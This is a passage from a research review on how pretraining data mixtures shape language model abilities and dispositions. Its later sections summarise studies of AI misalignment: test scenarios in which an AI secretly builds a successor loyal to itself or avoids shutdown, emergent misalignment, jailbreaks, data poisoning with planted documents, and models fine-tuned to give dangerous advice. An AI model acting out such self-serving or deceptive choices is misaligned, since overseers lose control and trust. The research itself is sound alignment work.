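Some abilities improved with more code in both designs. In one test, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the hardest part uses grammatical structures in positions the model has not seen. The fitted line for that part rises by 14.7 points between no code and all code in the competitive design, and by 16.5 points in the additive one. Arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers, though in the competitive design it peaked at 40% to 50% code.

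Other abilities got worse in both designs, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared root of a set of words, working out what a speaker is implying, and general knowledge. The additive models were trained on just as much text as the model without code, so displaced text alone can't explain the decline. One possible explanation is that code competes with text for the model's capacity. Petty and colleagues suggest another, that a smaller proportion of language in the training data weakens tendencies useful for linguistic tasks.

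They also tested whether code improves performance in general by comparing the trends observed on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design with trends from shuffled data. Code significantly increased the spread of the trends (*p* = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (*p* = 0.006), but did not significantly change the mean. Its effect was therefore uneven across tasks, and the paper's conclusion that code helps in aggregate goes further than this test supports.

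#### What counts as code

A much larger study challenges the view that code improves reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanations. They then removed only the standalone programs and scaled up everything else in proportion. The table shows how much better or worse the model trained with the programs did in mathematics than the model trained without them.

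| Test | Effect of including standalone programs |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.2% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% |

The average across all their mathematics tests was 14.4% lower. They attribute the conflict with earlier work to that work's broader definition of code, which included web formats such as Markdown and HTML. An experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced 15% of the training data for code-only models with GitHub issues, programming questions and notebooks, reasoning improved by 6.3% and programming got 9.4% worse.

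The table reports relative changes, so a fall from 4% of problems solved to just over 1% would appear as −71.5%. Removing the programs also raised the share of mathematical text, which is itself likely to improve mathematical ability. If programs had been 20% of the corpus, the share of every other source would have grown by a quarter. The experiment does show that standalone programs were a poor use of the budget for a developer who wants a model to solve hard problems, but it is weaker evidence that programs interfere with mathematical ability.

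Experiments that measure loss suggest the opposite. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one data source at a time and measured the loss on code, mathematics and general-knowledge problems. A collection of code helped with mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped with code. This result and the earlier one could both be right, because code may make the symbols and layout of a solution more predictable without helping the model solve hard problems.

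Fine-tuning results don't resolve the conflict. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares four versions of each of 14 models: one without fine-tuning, and others fine-tuned on code, ordinary language, or an equal blend of the two. One of the two versions fine-tuned with code came first on 64% of ordinary-language tasks, but chance alone would give 50%. The figure for understanding mathematics and code was more convincing, at 86%.

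Coding ability consists of several skills, and the same training data can improve one while weakening another. When Zhao and colleagues compared models trained with and without mathematical text, including it raised scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37.1% but lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, by 17.3%. Averaging the two changes would have shown a modest benefit.

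They then kept the share of mathematics fixed but changed its contents. They trained a classifier to recognise code, used it to pick out mathematical texts with a similarly explicit structure, and put more of those into the mixture. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, although GSM8K scores fell by 6.3%. This change was about as large as the one from removing all the standalone programs, so a coefficient for "mathematics" or "code" may depend heavily on how a developer filtered the source.

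### How often small runs pick the better corpus

*DataDecide* is the most systematic test of whether results from small models can predict which data will make a larger model more capable. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Most of the corpora are web text filtered in different ways. A few change the proportions of sources, for example by removing code from a collection or by blending two collections so that one makes up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mixture.

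The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the corpus that gave a small model the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks also did so for a model with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, which leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Training each of these models took about 2% of the compute used for a 1-billion-parameter model. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

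The success rate varied greatly by benchmark. Tiny models could predict the better corpus for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. Predicting it for HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, took far more compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained copies of the large models. A benchmark is easy to predict when corpora differ widely in their scores or when repeated runs give nearly the same score. At 1 billion parameters, changing only the random seed could make scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

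Scoring small models by the probability they give to the correct answer improved their predictions on two programming tests, including HumanEval, from nearly useless to about 80% correct. For several benchmarks, this method reached that level with 0.01% of the large model's compute, roughly what a model with 10 million parameters requires.

For mathematics, predictions from small models' results remained close to chance when the question was which corpus would let the large model solve more problems. They were right over 80% of the time when the question was which corpus would make the large model give the correct answer a higher probability. The large models probably solved too few problems for their accuracy to separate the corpora, so the near-chance result may be another floor effect, this time at the target size.

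In small runs, the combined probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted the better corpus about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this combined probability may reflect how much text about the test's subject the model was trained on. A small run can therefore identify the better corpus without showing any of the ability the test measures. Closer to the target size, ordinary accuracy became the better predictor.

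### Knowledge that appears all at once

In the experiments described so far, the loss changed smoothly and only accuracy jumped. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found jumps in the loss as well. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into web text. They asked models with 70 million parameters to complete sentences about these people. With biographies at 10% to 25% of the mixture, the models recalled almost nothing after 32 billion tokens. Recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. In models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, recall rose from almost nothing at 30% of the mixture to about 80% at 40% of the mixture.

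Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, one of the smaller models recalled almost none of them, even after training on 512 billion tokens in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

Like Dai and Zheng, they explain this by competition for the model's limited capacity. Let *r* be the share of biographies and *p* the frequency of each fact within them. A unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers the overall loss by *rp*. If a unit spent on web text lowers the loss on web text by *v*, it lowers the overall loss by (1 − *r*)*v*. The model learns the biographies only if:

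$$r\,p > (1 - r)\,v$$

Suppose *p* = 4 and *v* = 1. The threshold is then a 20% share of biographies. At 19%, a unit of capacity is worth 0.76 on biographies and 0.81 on web text, so the model uses it for web text. At 21%, the values are 0.84 and 0.79, so the model uses it for biographies. Because every biography appears equally often, nearly all of them become worth learning at the same point.

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so *v* is smaller and the threshold is lower. If the loss on web text falls as a power law in model size *M* with exponent α, the threshold frequency for learning a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but they measured 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

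The theory also predicts that discarding part of a source can help, because each remaining fact then appears more often. In a test with 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the full set at any share of the training mixture up to 30%. Accuracy rose to 40% when the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies, but was almost zero when they kept 62.5%. A cap on repetition like the one in Olmix works against this by limiting how often any fact can appear.

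A smooth formula fitted to runs on only one side of such a threshold would mislead a developer about the other side. If the runs contained 10% to 25% biographies, the formula would wrongly imply that the source is useless, whereas one fitted above the threshold would predict gains at 10% that don't exist. Experiments with small proxy models can also mislead, because a source that doesn't improve them may be valuable to a larger model.

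Yet smooth laws predict the loss on real sources well, and the same capacity argument suggests why. Wikipedia contains facts of very different frequencies, and each fact has its own threshold. As Wikipedia's share grows, the facts become worth learning a few at a time, and these many small steps add up to a smooth curve. Dai and Zheng's theory assumes a similar spread of frequencies. A law can therefore predict the loss on Wikipedia accurately without predicting whether the model knows a particular rare fact.

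Learning a simple procedure can also involve a threshold. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. The ability to do this calculation appeared abruptly as the collection's share of the training data or the model's size increased. The researchers leave more complex reasoning to future work.

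### A best share for each ability

If abilities respond differently to data, each may have its own best share of the training mixture. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) looked for these shares in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more specialised set of data. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on 30 mixtures of five kinds of synthetic logic problem, using five random seeds for each mixture. As the share of each kind increased, accuracy on that kind rose and then fell. Shares between 10% and 40% worked best for all five kinds.

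They then carried a compromise mixture through the same post-training as a model that had skipped mid-training.

| Kind of problem | Fitted best share | Share in the compromise | Accuracy without mid-training | Accuracy with the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 9.9% | 9.7% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| Formal logic | 15.0% | 15.8% | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Invented operations | 15.9% | 11.8% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
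| Counterfactuals | 26.0% | 30.4% | 87.6% | 94.0% |
| Constraint puzzles | 35.1% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 26.7% |
| Average | – | – | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The average rose by over 4 points, mostly because of formal logic, while ciphers got worse. Xu and Zheng point out that the five best shares add up to more than the whole mixture, but the total is 101.9%, so the conflict is slight. A bigger problem is that the fitted peaks moved by as much as 17.5 points with a model half the size. Six mixtures that Xu and Zheng had kept out of the fit confirmed the general shape of the curves but not the location of the peaks.

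Post-training can also reverse how a mixture experiment ranks models. Mid-training on a mixture with no invented operations cut accuracy on them from 60.4% to 33.2%, while a model trained on an equal-share mixture reached 77.2%. After identical fine-tuning that included such problems, the first model scored 94.0% and the second 86.0%.

Xu and Zheng conclude that gaps left by mid-training are hard to correct later. Fine-tuning aimed at a model's weakest kinds of problem raised 116 of 120 scores, but it closed none of 240 gaps between kinds of problem to within 5 points. Many of those gaps, however, have little to do with the mixture. Even without mid-training, the model scored 88.8% on invented operations and 22.8% on constraint puzzles. Comparing the same ability across mixtures is more informative. Fan, Paparas and colleagues did this and found a moderate correlation between accuracy before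 and after fine-tuning, averaging about 0.5 in their smaller models and 0.6 in the larger ones.

### Evidence that would tie a share to an ability

To test convincingly whether code improves a model's ability to solve multi-step mathematical problems, researchers would keep 80 billion tokens of ordinary text the same in every run and vary only another 20 billion. One run would use standalone programs for those 20 billion, and others would use code with explanations, worked mathematics or more ordinary text. Comparing the runs would show how code compares with each alternative. A further run on the 80 billion tokens alone, as in the additive design of Petty and colleagues, would show whether adding code helps, does harm or makes no difference.

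Researchers would then repeat the comparison with at least two model sizes and several shares, since testing one share on either side of a threshold doesn't locate it. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, five seeds per mixture would give the difference between two mixtures a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment could reliably detect effects of around 4 points.

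A test of whether pretraining on code improves reasoning or only makes mathematical notation more familiar would need problems that vary in their number of steps but share the same vocabulary and layout. If code improves reasoning, its advantage should grow with the number of steps, by more than the compounding of small errors would predict. If it only makes the notation more familiar, it should also raise the probability of wrong answers written in that notation. Petty and colleagues ran a similar check, on whether code had merely taught their models to balance brackets. In nearly every case it had not, which makes their result on logical formulas better evidence of an ability than a higher score alone would be. Comparing the models again after identical post-training would show whether the advantage remains in the model that people use.

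## Whether mixture proportions shape a model's dispositions

A model's dispositions are how it tends to behave, as distinct from what it can do. For example, two models can be equally able to write a convincing lie but differ in how often they write one. Developers mostly try to set dispositions in post-training, when they fine-tune the model on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

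Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour is settled before post-training begins. Some think a model acquires lasting tendencies from its pretraining text, which post-training only masks superficially. Others think pretraining leaves a wide range of behaviour open and post-training largely determines what users see. To test this, researchers can pretrain several models on different text and give them all the same post-training. If the first view is right, the models should still behave differently afterwards.

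### Adding and removing text about AI

The web is full of writing about AI, from research on deceptive systems to novels about murderous robots. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave might behave the same way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents (midtraining).

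The researchers trained one model on the natural text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove everything related to AI, about 9% of the corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained two more on the natural text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of each training stage, or 5.5 billion tokens in total. The synthetic documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

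The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. For instance, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The score is how often the model picks that action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503.

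| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training, covered questions | Before, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions | After, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Natural, plus badly behaved AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Natural, plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

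Post-training used about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and the scores after it come from models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. A gap of 24 points between the first and last rows remained after post-training, which is the best single piece of evidence for lasting tendencies.

The held-back questions show that the model had not simply memorised answers, but they are a fairly undemanding test. The same language model wrote both sets of questions, and the synthetic documents dealt with the same kinds of risk. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction about kind and loyal AIs instead, it helped much less. They suggest that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test. Choosing between two written options also shows only what the model predicts an AI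 assistant would do, and the model itself may act differently when given real tools and a long task.

The study used only one amount of each kind of synthetic document, so it cannot show whether 0.1% would have worked nearly as well as 1%, or whether 3% would have worked better. Natural writing about AI also differs from synthetic documents in much more than quantity, so comparing the first three rows does not isolate the effect of adding more bad AI text.

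They did vary when the documents appeared in training. Two further versions of each model had only 0.5 billion synthetic tokens in their training data, either spread through midtraining or placed in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The next table gives results on the covered questions, this time without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. For comparison, the model with natural text scored 44.7% before post-training and 34.9% after.

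| When the model saw the synthetic documents | Well-behaved AIs, before | After | Badly behaved AIs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding synthetic text late in pretraining changed the base model most, although it took only an eleventh of the synthetic tokens. Post-training then undid some of the change. Even so, adding good examples at the very end of pretraining worked about as well as adding them throughout, so a developer who already has a base model could use this method without repeating pretraining.

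The loss in ability was small but hard to measure precisely. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout, and to 47% with either late version. The largest losses were 11 points each on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. But the model with bad examples throughout lost 12 points on physical reasoning, while a model with good examples and no other text about AI lost nothing there and 11 points on school mathematics. This looks more like variation between runs than an effect of training for good behaviour. Each run cost about $35,000, and the researchers could not afford to repeat them with other random seeds. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could explain much of the rise from 45% to 51%.

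### What post-training changes

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found even stronger signs of lasting tendencies, though only for some behaviour. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each first-person comment, an AI assistant judges what it has just read against a written set of principles. The comments increased the number of training tokens by 0.55%. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments spread throughout its 500 billion tokens, and another with the same comments only near the end.

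After identical post-training, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 points less often than a model that had seen no comments. The late comments brought no improvement. This conflicts with the success of late documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, possibly because those documents described the tested situations directly, whereas the dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to new cases, which may take longer to learn. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found no single best time to start. Starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often made models most robust under ordinary use, but starting from the beginning made them easier to steer towards safe answers.

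Minder and colleagues also varied the post-training mixture, raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 60%. This hardly changed how the models did on the dilemmas, but it made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) much less successful, with most of the improvement coming from the first 5%. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples then raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models that had seen comments from the start also got worse on the dilemmas, but still did better than the others. So the two views may each be right about different dispositions, since in these models refusing harmful requests depended mostly on post-training, while choosing between values depended more on pretraining.

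However, the advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the pretraining comments. It largely vanished when the model was post-trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

*Alignment Pretraining* also contains some of the best evidence for the other view. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, a model of similar size, scored 7.7% on the covered questions when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. This is slightly better than the 9.3% scored by the model with good examples, although OLMo 2's developers did not use these documents. The comparison is loose because OLMo 2 differed in both pretraining and post-training, but it shows that a model can score low without special pretraining documents. On a personality questionnaire covering traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between Tice and colleagues'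 models.

Fine-tuning can also change a disposition quickly. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 4,100 good answers to one kind of request. In most cases misalignment fell almost to zero, even on other kinds of request.

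That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because these models had extensive safety training before they were misaligned. The good answers may have restored an old disposition instead of creating a new one, and a tendency from pretraining might be harder to change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier training and its fine-tuning both have an influence. A model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards, but the choice of fine-tuning data also mattered.

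### Pretraining shares and the spread of misalignment

Pretraining could also affect how badly a model's behaviour deteriorates when later training goes wrong. Askin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting, where it was feasible to pretrain a separate model for each mixture. The training text consists of sequences in an invented language, and the model has to perform tasks on them in several domains. Every task has two valid answers, which for one task are the last item in the sequence and the first. The researchers call one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful.

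Researchers pretrained four models the size of the smallest GPT-2, each with a different proportion of misaligned answers in its pretraining examples: 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100%. They then trained every model to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they trained each model for eight steps on misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

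When that single task was the easiest, the pretraining share made little difference. The model gave misaligned answers outside that task 15% to 18% of the time at all four shares. With the hardest task, this rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share went from 32.5% to 100%. The model also became somewhat more misaligned on the hard task itself, so the researchers divided the rate outside the task by the rate on it. This ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37, so the misalignment spread more widely relative to its level on the trained task.

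The rate elsewhere includes any misaligned answers that the earlier alignment training failed to remove, and these might be more common in models with a higher share. The flat result for the easy task makes this explanation less likely, since both experiments started from the same four models. Having only one model at each share is a larger problem. Askin and colleagues consider it an open question whether the same pattern holds in natural language, where repeating the experiment would cost far more.

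### Why toxic text can lead to a less toxic model

In the oddest result from *Alignment Pretraining*, a model given extra examples of badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than one pretrained on natural text (26.9% against 34.9%). In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already seen something similar with toxic text.

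Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They varied the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, using two random seeds for each share. They then used software to rate the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

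Without correction, models trained on more 4chan data were more toxic. With 10% 4chan data, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. After correction, the models trained on more 4chan data were less toxic. The table gives the scores after ordinary fine-tuning and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

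| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Preference training, Toxigen | Preference training, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so their directions in its internal space overlap. They define the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

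$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose that a model's directions for toxicity and for blunt but harmless speech, each of length one, have an overlap of 0.9. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.9 units away from bluntness. If the overlap is 0.3, the same push moves it only 0.3 units away from bluntness, so a developer can correct toxicity more strongly. In a tiny test model, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped much less with other directions as the pattern's share of the training data grew. In the real models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations recognised toxic text slightly but reliably better when 4chan made up 25% of the training data than when there was none.

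They also steered the models, shifting each model's activations away from toxicity while it generated text. At the strongest setting, the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 2.6 on Toxigen, and the model trained on clean data scored 19.8. But steering damaged the 10% model more, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar loss. Weak steering of the 10% model gave toxicity scores of 16.3 and 20.1 on the two tests at a loss of 2.65, while medium steering of the clean model gave 28.3 and 20.4 at a loss of 2.72. The 10% model was therefore much less toxic on one test and about equal on the other, with slightly lower loss.

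The models with more 4chan data also trained for longer, because the amount of clean text stayed the same, so runs with extra clean text would have been a useful control. The explanation also does not fully account for the results on AI behaviour. If seeing bad examples simply made bad behaviour easier to correct, seeing them late in training should have helped too, but the models that did so ended up worse than the one trained on natural text. Perhaps a model needs time to give a concept its own direction, though nobody has tested this.

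### Share or absolute amount

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, leaves open whether the effect of good examples of AI behaviour depends on their share of the training data or on their total amount. The difference matters to a developer deciding how many examples to write. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, matching the paper's 1% share would take 150 billion tokens of examples, while matching the amount would take 5 billion, or 0.03% of the run.

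Most of the experiments cannot show whether a model's dispositions depend on the share of a type of data or its amount, because the two rose together. In data poisoning research, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the outcome in pretraining depended on the number of planted documents, not their percentage. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that in fine-tuning the amount of clean data also mattered. General dispositions may not follow either pattern, because ordinary text contains many other examples of how an AI might act.

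This suggests measuring good examples as a share of the text about AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged about 46 billion tokens, so the 5 billion synthetic tokens in the main stage amounted to roughly a tenth of the AI-related text in the natural corpus. When that corpus was filtered, the synthetic tokens were nearly all of the AI-related text. Before post-training, the model trained on good examples and the unfiltered corpus chose misaligned actions 9.2% of the time, and the one trained on good examples and the filtered corpus 4.2%. After post-training there was no consistent difference. The rates were 13.2% and 15.6% respectively without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 9.3% and 7.3% with it. The amount of other text about AI seems to have mattered much less than whether the model saw good examples at all.

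Timing also complicates the link between data proportions and behaviour. The two late versions both had 0.5 billion synthetic tokens, or 0.09% of the whole run, yet they scored 6.0% and 0.9% before post-training. Synthetic text made up 1% of midtraining in one and half of the final billion tokens in the other. A formula that used only the total amount or the overall share would predict the same score for both.

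Researchers could use three runs to test whether the share or the amount of synthetic text matters at a given point in training. The first might use 100 billion tokens, including 1 billion synthetic tokens, the second 200 billion with 2 billion synthetic, and the third 200 billion with 1 billion synthetic. The first two runs should show the same effect if the share matters, and the first and third should if the amount matters. The researchers would also need runs of both lengths without synthetic text, and enough different documents to avoid repetition.

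### Whether a mixing law could predict a disposition

Nobody appears to have published a mixing law fitted to toxicity, misalignment or any other disposition. Developers who fit mixtures to something other than loss use measures of capability. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes fitting mixtures with about 60 proxy models per round, scored on groups of capabilities. Li and colleagues call for a formula that relates how often a concept appears in pretraining to how easily developers can control it afterwards, but do not offer one.

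The exponential law cannot describe toxicity that falls and then rises again, but Scheffé's second-order model can, because with two sources it is a quadratic. Fitted to the five preference-training scores in the table, it puts the lowest toxicity at about 14% 4chan on both sets of prompts. This calculation is not in the paper, and five points are too few to test it properly. Fitted to the uncorrected models, the same formula would put the lowest toxicity at 0% 4chan. Researchers would therefore have to post-train every proxy model before scoring it.

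Noise is harder to deal with. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how misalignment varies with the amount of training text. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice in that mode and tested it outside the mode. Across nine amounts of text, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of dangerous advice was lowest at 300 million tokens (26%) and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion.

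But an earlier model, trained on a different sample of 300 million tokens, had scored 21%. The two runs used the same amount of text but differed by 5 points, nearly half the 12-point rise that makes the curve turn upwards. The settings chosen for this model also did not work consistently for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, so a developer could not safely copy the best amount from one size to another.

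Rare behaviour makes the noise worse. Toxicity and two-choice questions give rates of 10% to 50%, which a few thousand prompts can measure well. But if a model does something seriously harmful in one response out of 10,000, a sample of 3,000 responses has a 74% chance of containing no case. Measuring that rate to within roughly a fifth would take about 250,000 responses from every proxy model. Researchers can instead record the probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer, as Minder and colleagues did with the options in their dilemmas. This gives a smoother score, but it may partly reflect how familiar the model is with the wording, as Magnusson and colleagues suspected for tests of ability.

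The number of runs is another obstacle. Mao and Du had 512, and even the 75 that Olmix would need for 24 sources would cost about $2.6 million at the price of a run in *Alignment Pretraining*. Smaller proxies are cheaper but may miss the effect entirely, much as a source can look useless below a threshold. When Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including comments from the start of pretraining improved its choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger model. In a swarm of the smaller models, the comments would have seemed hardly worth including.

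A more realistic study would vary only the share of documents about well-behaved AIs and keep the proportions among the ordinary sources fixed. Testing five shares with three seeds each would take 15 runs, or about $525,000 at the same price. The results would show whether the effect levels off, reverses or has a threshold.
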